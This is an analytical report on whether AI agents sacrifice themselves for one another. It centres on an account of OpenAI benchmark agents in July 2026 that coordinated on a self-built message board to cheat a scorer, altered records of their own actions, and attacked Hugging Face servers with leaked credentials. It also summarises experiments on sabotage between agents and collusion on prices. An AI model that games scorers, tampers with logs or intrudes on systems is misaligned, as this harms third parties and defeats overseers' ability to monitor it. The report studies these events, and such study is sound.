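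### Agents that share a goal but not a reward

A developer can also tell a group of agents to work towards the same goal. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes several experiments that did this with its Claude models. Anthropic doesn't say whether it had trained any of these models on a team's reward, so the experiments show how the models respond to a shared instruction.

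In one experiment, 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, but they all had the same instructions and could post on a shared forum. They reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. With a model called Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws while producing 27 million tokens, the chunks of text that language models read and write. Independent agents running the same model found 21 flaws while producing 6.5 million tokens. The group found about 10 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.

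Much of this advantage came from where the agents searched. Anthropic had told the independent agents to search only the core code, while the group could search anywhere and made roughly half of its finds outside the core. Anthropic judges the two methods about equally efficient within the core. The group's agents organised themselves to some extent by building tools and specialising in particular kinds of flaw. But they hardly depended on one another, because an agent that missed a flaw didn't spoil anyone else's work. The model also mattered a lot, since a group running Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

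Anthropic then gave groups of 10 to 80 agents a task in which they did depend on one another, which was to build a text-based fantasy game for web browsers in 12 hours. Anthropic tried five models and three sets of instructions. One set told the agents to form teams, another specified the roles, and the third made one agent chief executive. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad.

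The models failed to cooperate in different ways, and more capable models did not always cooperate better. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files but kept proposing conflicting changes and then abandoning them. In groups of 80, they proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively and completed few. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes accepted, but largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only agents running Sonnet 5, the newest of the five models, shared files and still got most of their work accepted.

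Being copies of one model didn't make the agents good at dividing work either. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. When Anthropic asked a group to work together while each agent created something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of project, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate but each is tempted not to, the agents settled on the same strategy and all stopped cooperating at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

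Agents can also hurt a group's performance by not sharing what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire, and distributed the facts so that those known to all four favored the wrong option. To choose correctly, the agents had to share what only they knew and persuade the others to take it seriously. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, while groups running other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. The result resembles free-riding because agents didn't contribute all they could have, but none gained anything by holding back.

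Agents also cooperated in a game where they had no common goal. Anthropic told between three and eight agents to sell the same product and maximise their own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any channel, they still matched one another's prices by watching public listings. Self-interest is enough to explain this, because each seller does better if nobody starts a price war. Cooperation among agents is therefore weak evidence that anyone has rewarded them as a team.

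The closest thing to self-sacrifice in these experiments came from agents with incompatible goals. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. Copies of every model tested soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work. But 98% of the 120 runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several of these runs, the agents agreed to measure which version of the program performed best, and the losers gave up the task their users had set.

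Each agent exchanged an endless fight for a chance of winning, so agreeing to the contest wasn't itself a sacrifice. In its reasoning, one agent looked for a test that would seem neutral but that its own language would probably win. But the losers kept their word when they had nothing more to gain from the contest and could have resumed the fight. This looks a little like KAM1196A's "We'll honor", though the Mythos 5 agents may also have judged that more fighting would be hopeless, or that their users would prefer a program that worked.

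### The comparison these studies leave out

None of these studies compares how willing copies of one language model are to sacrifice themselves when rewarded as a team or individually. Hong and colleagues varied whether the helper learned at all, Xu and colleagues varied whether the model worked alone or in a team, and Anthropic varied the model, the size of the group and the instructions. They measured correct answers, time saved, flaws found and code accepted, none of which would show whether an agent had ruined its own prospects to help the others.

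To test this directly, researchers would give every agent its own task and train two copies of a model identically, except that one would be rewarded for its own results and the other for the team's. Both copies would then face a common obstacle, with each agent scored separately, and the researchers would count how often each copy gave up its run. They would also need to vary how much an agent had to lose and whether another agent had asked it to give up. If the team-rewarded copy gave up good prospects more often without being asked, the reward would be the likely cause. If both copies did so only when another agent told them to, obedience would be a better explanation.

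Such a test looks feasible, at least for small models. Xu and colleagues needed about 3,000 hours on high-end graphics processors to train their 4-billion-parameter model, so training two copies might take around 6,000. The result might not hold for a model as large as HPIM, but it would show whether a shared reward can make a language model give up a score it could otherwise have had.

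## What happened among the OpenAI agents in July 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill. Each task named a piece of software and one flaw in it, and the agent was supposed to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents were told they would fail if they used any other method.

The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs are impossible to exploit through the named flaw, though they didn't intend this. The tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved make up only 22% of the test. If both figures are right, models must have obtained the flags for some of the other tasks in unintended ways.

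### Earlier message boards

OpenAI's agents had built message boards before. OpenAI reports that on 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a store of software packages that many agents shared: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find notes like this and add their own.

In late June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the store. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. The staff on call traced the activity to ExploitGym and an improvised message board, but decided they didn't need to stop the test. On 4 July, the agents' traffic brought the store down. OpenAI replaced it, which erased the messages, and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response didn't yet know that the board existed or why it mattered.

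The July agents therefore started without a board. But most of the agents that later built one ran on HPIM, which OpenAI had trained while the earlier boards were in use.

### One request for help

On the evening of 8 July, an agent that later called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible, because the target program discarded the output of the faulty code. It had noticed traces of other agents in the shared store and reasoned that some might be working on related tasks. It left a short request for ideas in a folder name, where any of them could see it.

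Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Newcomers generally understood the board's clipped messages at once, perhaps because the agents were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Such similarity had hindered the agents in Anthropic's game experiment, but here it seems to have helped.

PHASEONE10841 didn't realise what it had started and reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time. This was partly true, since other agents had started a smaller board about five hours earlier without its knowledge.

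At first, the agents mostly worked together on real solutions. Within hours, they had also found a way to work out the flag for any task. The benchmark's paper had convinced them that the scorer would check how they had obtained the flag, so they didn't simply submit it. METR and Redwood told Forlini (2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*) that nearly all the agents' effort went into getting past this non-existent check.

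OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and many of them found the board. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent over 70,000 messages and files. They were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to join.

### Handing over and handing out work

About ten hours after PHASEONE10841 founded the board, a new agent arrived with the same task and a much larger budget. Wijk and colleagues call it PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted the second part of its name. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that the new agent "can take over research" and sent it a file of findings and unfinished projects. PHASEONE10841 kept running for at least several more hours, but the projects no longer depended on its budget.

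PHASEONE[big] decided that it should "not own everything" and began giving work to other agents. It sent hundreds of assignments, most of them about making cheating look legitimate to the scorer. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on 9 July to around 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active.

Agents that accepted these assignments often split them up and passed parts on. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work descended from PHASEONE[big]. With such a small sample, the true share could be roughly 15% to 50%.

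The agent had a lot of influence for one that nobody had put in charge, but most of the board's traffic was agents exchanging information. Of the messages that Wijk and colleagues could classify, excluding files, over half shared information or ideas, and more than a quarter were questions or requests. Only about 5% were explicitly about coordination, such as assigning a task or asking others to wait. These shares are rough because the classification relied largely on each message's opening words.

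Delegating a problem didn't guarantee progress on it. The agents' test environments sometimes crashed and restarted, and many agents wanted to know why. One of them, OUR057A, predicted a wave of restarts from very little evidence and told others to prepare for it. Other agents quickly debunked the prediction. PHASEONE[big] then put another agent, US58, in charge of the problem. US58 tried many approaches without much success, and the next large waves surprised the agents. Finally, an agent called NEWSIG built an automated log of restarts, which seems to have revealed one minor detail of how the restarts worked.

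Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have reached, even with a very long run. They didn't run experiments to check this, and they say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. The group's clearest advantage is that other agents can learn from what the scorer did after an agent submitted its answer. The agent that submitted it can't use this information because its run is over.

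### Owners, holds and vetoes

The agents developed rules to avoid interfering with one another. An agent could "own" a file or project, post HOLD to ask others to leave something alone, or post VETO to block a proposal. These rules depended largely on agents choosing to follow them.

Sometimes they did so carefully. An agent that Wijk and colleagues call B owned a file that its team needed, and the file disappeared while B wasn't responding. Agent D had a copy but hesitated to post it, because the team had agreed that only one agent should write to that location. It looked up how long a teammate had waited in a similar case, announced a countdown and posted the copy when nobody objected. B later returned and thanked D for taking over.

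A veto also stopped an agent from emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. The agent had asked the board for consent, and another agent, 38148c, objected that the email would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to get access. 38148c had made some of the discoveries that allowed the attack on Hugging Face, so it was not opposed to intrusion in general.

In other cases, the rules failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, heard nothing and went ahead. Another put a HOLD on some files, then found that a different agent had changed them anyway and that its own next job would run the wrong thing. It couldn't tell whether the other agent had been reckless or malicious.

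New conventions didn't always catch on at the first attempt. On 9 July, an agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but none did. About five hours later, another agent set up one too, apparently independently, because the main list of messages had become too long. This time, other agents used the mailbox, and the practice spread. Wijk and colleagues counted over 19,000 messages that used mailboxes by the end of 13 July.

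The agents also had trouble knowing who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent accidentally posted as another and triggered a response it hadn't wanted. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, so readers could check that they came from the same sender as earlier ones. By the end of the day, 19 agents had published the keys needed for this check and sent 429 signed messages. But at least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

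### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began with a request on the board. On the morning of 9 July, PHASEONE10841 came across a restricted dataset on Hugging Face that it thought might be useful, and asked whether anyone had credentials. The next morning, 38148c found working credentials on the public internet and posted them.

Early on 11 July, 38148c found a way to get private data from Hugging Face's servers. Another agent reproduced the method and posted it to the board. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join in, mostly to learn how the scorer worked. An agent called MARB051 created a place on the board to organise the attack.

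That afternoon, an agent called JAN183411 ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It then became one of the main coordinators, assigning other agents to specialised "lanes" of work. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments related to the attack but didn't lead it, so the group could take on its largest project without its best-known organiser in charge.

By OpenAI's count, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

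About 700 agents took part in the attack in total. At first, only about 20% of the agents on the board were involved, but the share rose quickly once 38148c's method had worked. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. That is at least 480 agents, so at most about 220 of the attackers had arrived later.

The 90% figure describes agents that had already found the board and stayed active on it, and had often spent hours working on ways to cheat, so it can't show how many of the other agents OpenAI launched would have joined if asked. It also counts agents that may have taken part only briefly before returning to something else.

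At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. The eleven agents that Wijk and colleagues identified as the attack's most important coordinators had all stopped by early that morning. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that something outside the agents' control ended the runs, because they saw no agents discussing a shared deadline. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Nobody knows whether the group would have found a general way past the scorer if it had kept going.

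Forlini reports that OpenAI didn't know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later. When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, after investigating a separate alert, OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible.

On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the first group had left in the shared store and used them to regain administrator control of it. Wijk and colleagues also found that a later set of agents had rediscovered the message board and started signing messages in the same way.

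### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. During the first two, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained about 30% of the relevant activity. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI gave them most of the rest, bringing the total to about 1,300.

The extra transcripts changed their understanding considerably. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the group's projects, but learned that it was an agent's name. They also discovered that agents had succeeded in altering some of the records of their own actions.

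To check whether the larger set was complete, they took 100 random messages from the board and searched for the agents that wrote them. For 93 messages, they found the exact action that produced each one, and they found likely authors for nearly all the others. The transcripts therefore seem to cover almost every agent that used the board, although many are missing short stretches of activity.

Interpreting the transcripts was harder. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that did most of this work produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. They missed a large amount of data when preparing one draft chart and invented differences between two datasets.

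The analysis agents could also be too forgiving. One agent in the incident had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face with a harmless-sounding description. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent that reported this didn't make clear that the act was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the submission. Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed.

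Some of the numbers are therefore much more reliable than others. The count of early messages comes from the board and mostly required separating messages from files. The estimates that 700 agents joined the attack, that over 90% of established members took part, and that PHASEONE[big] sent 10% of assignments all depend on a model's reading of the material. Misreadings could easily shift the percentages, but they are unlikely to have turned a handful of attackers into hundreds.

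### Objections to METR's terms

OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, and METR agreed to address seven questions about them. These terms excluded the origins of the behaviour in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how well OpenAI responded. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and it redacted details of the agents' budgets and of how it had trained HPIM, among other things. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

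Critics argue that an investigation on these terms isn't independent. OpenAI could edit the report and would decide whether to invite METR back after a future incident, which gives METR a reason to avoid offending it. One critic would prefer something modeled on the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and some want governments to require such investigations by law.

Others object to the dates METR studied. In a transcript from 26 June, the first day covered, an agent finds a message board already in use and seems to describe another agent as coordinating the work. The group's habits may therefore have formed earlier, in a period METR had agreed not to study. One critic said METR should have asked for the earlier records and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused.

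Wijk and colleagues address some of this in their report. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits, but it relies on good relationships with AI companies, and the team worried that companies might stop inviting outsiders in if doing so became too burdensome. They acknowledge that this affected their judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. They also note that OpenAI invited them back twice to fill gaps in their data, and they call the exercise an excellent precedent. METR's side replied to the complaint about dates that root causes were out of scope.

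METR's interest in future access did influence the report, as critics say and Wijk and colleagues acknowledge. But it seems more likely to have softened the wording than to have changed the account of the main events. Hugging Face investigated the attack separately and found stolen credentials that matched those OpenAI found. Some of the most embarrassing facts, including the 27 June decision to let the test continue, come from OpenAI's own report.

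The restricted scope is harder to excuse. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact prompt given to the agents, and outsiders can't examine the agents' earlier training. Without this information, outsiders can describe in some detail how the group formed, but they have much less evidence about why its members were so willing to work for one another.

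## Do agents sacrifice themselves for other agents?

Some of the July agents agreed to risk or end their own runs so that others could learn something, and at least one seems to have lost its run as a result. Most of those that agreed thought they had little left to lose. One agent that still saw value in its run decided not to take the risk.

### Five agents that faced the choice

Wijk and colleagues describe five agents in enough detail to compare. Agent 53927 tried to make its own test environment restart, which could crash it permanently. KAM1196A promised to disable the program it was supposed to attack, hoping that an easier version would replace it. The other three worked on tripwires, which are small programs that an agent leaves running when it submits its answer and that send the board a message about the scorer. The agent can't use the message, and a faulty tripwire could disrupt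 the scoring and make it fail.

| Agent | What it stood to lose | Who asked | Stated reasoning | What it did | What is not known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53927 | A small remaining budget | 62370 | None published | Ran the test; its transcript ends right afterwards | Why it agreed |
| KAM1196A | Its remaining budget, in a run it thought it would fail | ARVO36861B | "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice" | Promised, tried to delay, then decided to go ahead | Whether it went ahead |
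| EARLY[big] | A very large budget, though it was poisoned | Other agents on the board | "Our own utility maybe already near zero" | Agreed to end its run early | How the experiment went |
| URI23816B | A run that was nearly over | Recruiters working for PHASEONE[big] | None published | Submitted its answer with a working tripwire | Why it agreed, and whether it passed |
| 49903 | A run it thought worth protecting | Nobody, as far as is known | "risk maybe >20%. Don't." | Deleted its tripwire minutes before submitting | Whether it passed |

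Agent 53927 is the clearest case of an agent that lost its run. Agent 62370 asked it to volunteer for a test and told it that the test would put its remaining budget at risk. Agent 53927 accepted, announced the test and never reported back. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that it had crashed permanently and warned everyone not to repeat the test, which was a modest benefit to the group. None of 53927's reasoning is available, so we don't know whether it wanted to help, took the request as an instruction or thought its run was hopeless anyway.

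URI23816B gave the group more and may have lost nothing. At least a dozen agents offered it advice, files or corrections. Its tripwire then revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used this to aim their own tripwires more precisely. A tripwire that works properly doesn't spoil the agent's score, so URI23816B could still have passed its task.

KAM1196A's promise is a less clear case of self-sacrifice than "We'll honor" suggests. When it first promised to run the experiment, it reasoned that "We should obey collective", which sounds more like obedience than generosity. On 11 July, it also developed a way to falsify the record of its actions and thought this might let it pass. Wijk and colleagues don't say whether this came before or after the promise, but KAM1196A evidently didn't always regard its run as worthless.

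EARLY[big], the agent that wrote "Sacrifice rational", in theory had the most to lose. It worried that ending its run early would forfeit its chance, and agreed only after other agents urged it to. The published excerpts don't show it learning anything new about its chances in between, so it may have just settled on the estimate that made agreeing look sensible.

### The agent that backed out

Agent 49903 matters most because it came up with tripwires. Its proposal to the other agents relied on the message board, which let an agent pass on information after its own run had ended. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried the idea almost at once, and a few got messages back from the real scorer.

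When 49903 was about to submit its own answer, it had a more ambitious tripwire ready, which would also have tested a way of tampering with the scoring. It then estimated that the tampering would help only in the "remaining <5%" of cases, because it was more than 90% confident in the evidence for the flag it had worked out. It first put the risk of sabotaging itself above 10%, then at perhaps more than 20%. These rough guesses don't quite fit together, but they imply that the tripwire could add at most about 5 percentage points to its chance of passing and might take away 20.

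The lines that Wijk and colleagues quote seem to be about 49903's own score. If 49903 had given other agents much weight, its calculation could easily have favored taking the risk. Suppose, for example, that the tripwire had a 1% chance of finding something that raised 300 other agents' chances of passing by 20 percentage points each. The expected gain would be 0.01 × 300 × 0.2 = 0.6 passes, three times the 0.2 that 49903 thought it was risking.

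Wijk and colleagues summarise the decision as a judgement that there was already enough evidence for the flag and that the discovery would add too little to justify the risk. 49903 may therefore have thought that the group would gain almost nothing. If so, it refused to take a 20% risk for very little, which doesn't show that it was indifferent to the others.

On both readings, 49903 weighed its own prospects and protected them. It also appears to have doubted the theory that led other agents to give up on their own prospects. It planned to rely on the same kind of flag that the poisoned agents thought would fail them, and it treated a strict scorer as only one possibility. One case can't show that agents with better prospects refuse more often, especially as nobody is known to have pressed 49903 to go ahead. But it is the only one of the five cases in which an agent decided against the experiment,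 and it is easy to overlook. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* has a section headed "They sacrificed their own" that quotes EARLY[big] and the message to KAM1196A but doesn't mention 49903.

### Which cases count as self-sacrifice?

Agent 53927 probably lowered its own expected score to raise that of others, since 62370 had told it about the risk and the stated purpose was to inform the board. It sacrificed little if it had little chance of finishing its task. URI23816B is a weaker example, because it accepted some risk of a malfunction near the end of its run but may not have expected to lose much.

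Whether KAM1196A and EARLY[big] sacrificed themselves depends on whether they had a small chance of passing or none. An agent with no chance can't lower its expected score, so nothing it does for the group is self-sacrifice under this definition. If it thinks it has a 2% chance, giving that up does count. Both agents wrote as though they had something left to lose. KAM1196A's "gut" objected to throwing away its budget, and EARLY[big] wrote "maybe already near zero", not zero. If they did give up their remaining chances, their sacrifices were very small.

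This pattern results partly from how the group picked its volunteers. Recruiters looked for agents that were poisoned or nearly out of budget, because these had the least reason to refuse. Similarly, a test subject that another agent asked to accept "permadeath" said it was helping because it expected the scorer to reject it even if it later captured the flag properly. The cases are therefore much better evidence of what agents do when they expect their run to fail than of whether they would give up a run that was going well.

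Other agents took risks without clearly having been chosen to. On the evening of 9 July, volunteers were testing a way to interfere with the records of their own actions when an agent called ARVO66040 noticed that they had all stopped posting and told the others to stop the experiment. Wijk and colleagues found that seven agents had stopped running in the five minutes before this warning, compared with at most four in any other five-minute period in the surrounding 16 hours. They couldn't confirm that the experiment was responsible. If it was, several agents lost their runs at once. But some may have hoped to benefit from the technique, and taking a risk that might help both you and the group is self-sacrifice only if you expect to end up worse off.

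### Cheap in the agents' eyes, possibly expensive in fact

As Wijk and colleagues understand it, a poisoned agent could have passed just by submitting its flag, so the agents misjudged what they were giving up. A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose a poisoned agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing if it carries on, and that an experiment has a 90% chance of ruining its run. It then expects to lose 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 passes by running the experiment. Suppose it also thinks the experiment has a 5% chance of raising 300 other agents' chances of passing by 20 percentage points each. The expected gain is 0.05 × 300 × 0.2 = 3 passes. An agent that believed this would refuse only if it cared very little about the others.

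Submitting the flag might actually have worked 95% of the time. In that case, how much the agent really lost through the experiment depends on whether it would have submitted the flag in the end, despite expecting to fail. The table uses 2% as the agent's actual chance of passing in any other way.

| Chance that it would have submitted the flag | Its real chance of passing without the experiment | Expected passes lost through the experiment |
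|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2% | 0.02 |
| 50% | 48.5% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.86 |

An agent would lose nearly 50 times as much as it thought if it was going to submit the flag anyway, but only what it expected if it would never have submitted it, because its mistake would already have kept it from passing. Wijk and colleagues didn't carefully investigate what agents submitted when their budgets ran out, so nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. An agent with no better answer had little reason not to try the flag, so the first row seems unlikely to hold for all of them.

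How much an agent actually gives up also depends on the experiment. A permanent crash like 53927's would have left no way to submit anything. The agents thought disabling the target program made failure almost certain, but if the scorer checked only the flag, an agent might still have been able to submit it and pass.

KAM1196A may not have had even that option. In the reconstructed message, ARVO36861B seems to ask it to finish with a deliberately wrong dummy answer instead of the flag, which was the only answer that would have let KAM1196A pass.

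The agents also overestimated how much they were helping. Other poisoned agents could also have passed by submitting their flags, so a better way to disguise a cheat did not help them.

The agents most needed to learn that nobody was checking. To find this out, an agent had to submit its flag and get the result back to the board. Suppose a tripwire had a 10% chance of getting the result back, and the news would have raised 300 agents' chances of passing from 2% to 95%. The expected gain would be about 28 passes, and the agent that ran the test would probably have passed too. The most useful experiment may therefore have required no sacrifice. PHASEONE[big] wanted tripwires to report whether an agent had passed, but the early tripwires that worked mostly showed that some process had read the flag, and URI23816B's showed only part of a command.

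If a model gives up a run that it believes has a 2% chance of success, that is weak evidence that it would give up one it believed had a 90% chance, even if the run's actual chance was 90%. But a false belief that spreads through a group can lead its members to abandon good work while each thinks it is giving up almost nothing.

### Help without repayment

Most of the help on the board was much less dramatic than this. Wijk and colleagues found that agents usually shared information and techniques freely, even when doing so had no clear benefit for their own tasks. One agent asked itself whether another's success would improve its own score, couldn't see how, and decided to help because it had a large budget. Another thought it might be unfair to keep a discovery to itself when so many others had tasks and deadlines.

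An agent gives up very little by posting a discovery it has already made. Researching another agent's problem takes more resources, but an agent with a large budget and an apparently impossible task may have no better use for them. This is real generosity in that others benefit and the helper gets nothing back, but most of it would fail the test of self-sacrifice or barely pass it.

Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, such as an agent concentrating on its own task while urging others to do the work that everybody needed, or trying to get them to work on its task instead. Agents preferred work that would help their own tasks, and a small fraction stayed focused on those tasks. But agents often joined whatever project was under way without much thought about whether it would benefit them.

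This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The researchers ran twelve systematic searches over the full set of transcripts, including one for agents helping their peers but none for free-riding. An agent that quietly uses others' findings is also harder to notice than one that announces a sacrifice. Free-riding could have been fairly common without anyone spotting it, though if most agents had done it, they would hardly have shared so many tools and findings on the board.

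Explicit trades were rare. In one, two agents agreed to look after each other's files so that the work would survive if either crashed. Trade works poorly for agents like these, because an agent whose run is about to end can't collect what others owe it. They also had less need to bargain than separate businesses do, since they faced a common obstacle.

The agents' apparent motives for joining the attack on Hugging Face are another reason for some caution about calling them altruists. Wijk and colleagues had a model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing more than one per agent. The model labelled 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or return a favour. The researchers had no time to check the labels in detail, but the gap is large. Some agents were concerned for the group, but nearly all had their own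 reason to take part because they faced the same obstacle.

### Experiments in which helping has a real cost

Few experiments make an agent give up something it needs for its own task to help another agent. *The Helpful Agent Problem* is one of them, because it varied how many turns each agent had as well as counting favours between agents.

| Turns available | Instruction | Favour rate |
|---|---|---|
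| 15 | None | 86% |
| 8 | None | 43% |
| 4 | None | 0% |
| 4 | Help when possible | 87% |

With four turns, the agents still completed 98% of their own tasks but dropped the favours. The last row shows that they could still help within four turns, because a single instruction was enough to make them start again. *The Helpful Agent Problem* therefore gives good evidence that agents offer less spontaneous help as helping takes up a larger share of their turns, at least for the agents tested.

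In July, the agents with the smallest turn budgets were the ones that volunteered, unlike in the experiment. Many July agents thought their tasks were impossible, so they had almost no use for their last few turns. The agents in the experiment had tasks they could finish, and spending a turn on another agent might keep them from finishing. Both results fit a model that helps when it thinks helping won't hurt its own chances of success. But if the July agents took requests on the board as instructions, the last row suggests they might have helped even when it hurt their own chances.

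*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026) describes a test with a more obvious sacrifice. An agent has a batch of computing jobs to finish by a deadline, and the shared server has just enough capacity for them. A second agent arrives and can't run anything unless the first pauses or cancels some of its jobs. The server and its queue are real, so an agent that gives up places in the queue puts its deadline at risk. But it loses no training reward, because the researchers were only testing the models.

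Grok 4.3 gave up places most often, followed by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so less often, though the most and least generous models differed by only 17 percentage points. This order is surprising because Grok was among the least sympathetic models when kindness required little sacrifice. It almost never comforted a subagent that had received abusive comments on its work, and it never comforted a fellow agent struggling with a proof. Claude comforted the subagent most often.

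A model's kind words are therefore a poor guide to whether it will give something up, which is a good reason not to put too much weight on the July agents' talk of altruism and the collective. Across their tests, Cassel and colleagues also found that Claude showed more regard for others when helping interfered less with its own work. This is consistent with the falling favour rates in the other experiment.

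They also varied which model the other agent was, and told the first agent through a label. Claude and Gemini treated their own model families better, while Grok treated other Groks worse. Averaged over the tests, the differences were at most 13 percentage points. Most of the July agents were copies of HPIM, so a preference for their own model could have made them more helpful. But the direction of this preference differs between models, so we can't assume that the result for Claude holds for HPIM.

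Cassel and colleagues say it is unclear whether the agents made the July sacrifices out of concern for one another's welfare. The agents might instead have regarded the whole group as themselves. The test of self-sacrifice doesn't depend on which explanation is right.

### Public goods games

In many other experiments, an agent can lose only points in a game. The standard example is a public goods game, in which players decide how many points to put into a common pot. Suppose there are four players, and the organiser doubles their contributions and divides the total equally. A player that puts in 1 point gets back only 0.5, while the other three gain 0.5 each, so a player scores higher by free-riding.

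*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), by Piedrahita and colleagues, reports that reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, free-ride in games like this. *You Only Align Once* (2026), by Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, cites it as evidence that agents often free-ride when they are supposed to collaborate. This seems to conflict with the July incident, where agents that also reasoned at length contributed a lot.

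The payoffs probably explain part of the difference. In a public goods game, every contribution reduces the player's own payoff, and the player knows by exactly how much. On the message board, a contribution was often a by-product of work the agent was doing for itself. *Corrupted by Reasoning* therefore gives reason to expect more free-riding if agents on a board like this had to give up something valuable for each contribution. It also suggests that more reasoning doesn't reliably make a model more generous. In July, explicit calculation led EARLY[big] to agree and 49903 to back out.

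Hsing and colleagues used a related game with two teams of five agents. In each of ten rounds, the members of a team discuss and then vote on whether to cooperate. If both teams cooperate, each gets 3 points. If neither does, each loses 3. If only one cooperates, it loses 6 and the other gains 6. Whatever the other team does, a team scores 3 points less by cooperating than by not cooperating, and the other team scores 9 more. In the final round all points are multiplied by ten, so a team scores 30 less by cooperating, and the other team has no later round in which to reciprocate.

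Teams of Qwen3-14B, a small model, cooperated in 24.8% of rounds. When the researchers trained one copy on examples of cooperative reasoning and persuasive argument and placed it in a team with four untrained copies, the rate rose to 62.2%. It was 38% when the trained agent could vote but not argue for its vote, so much of the increase came from what the agent said. A few agents that argue for cooperation can apparently change what a group does. But the team shares the loss equally, so the experiment doesn't show that one agent will ruin its own chances for the others.

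### Simulated starvation

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), two agents stand next to each other in a simulated world with no food. Each has 20 units of energy and loses at least 1 per step, and an agent with none left dies and disappears from the simulation. An agent can give some of its energy to the other, or kill it and take what it has. If an agent that isn't moving gives away 5 units, it will die five steps sooner and the other can live five steps longer. Sharing is therefore self-sacrifice, though the agent gives up only time in the simulation.

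The researchers ran the test with their normal prompt and again with one that called the situation a game. The table shows the proportion of trials in which an agent attacked or shared.

| Model | Attacked, normal prompt | Shared, normal prompt | Attacked, "game" | Shared, "game" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
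| GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 100% |

These rates are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per condition. With so few trials, a difference of one or two is not meaningful, but the contrast between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku is too large to dismiss as chance. The models are also old now, so the rates are no guide to what current ones would do. Models can probably still differ enormously in the same situation, and one word in the prompt can probably still change how some of them behave.

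Masumori and Ikegami also told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a deadly poison zone. GPT-4.1 always obeyed, although it had never shared energy with another agent. Claude 3.5 Haiku had shared in most trials but obeyed only a third of the time. An agent's willingness to die in a simulation when instructed is therefore different from its willingness to give something up for another agent. The distinction matters in cases like KAM1196A's, where the same message could have appealed to either.

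### Voting on one's own removal

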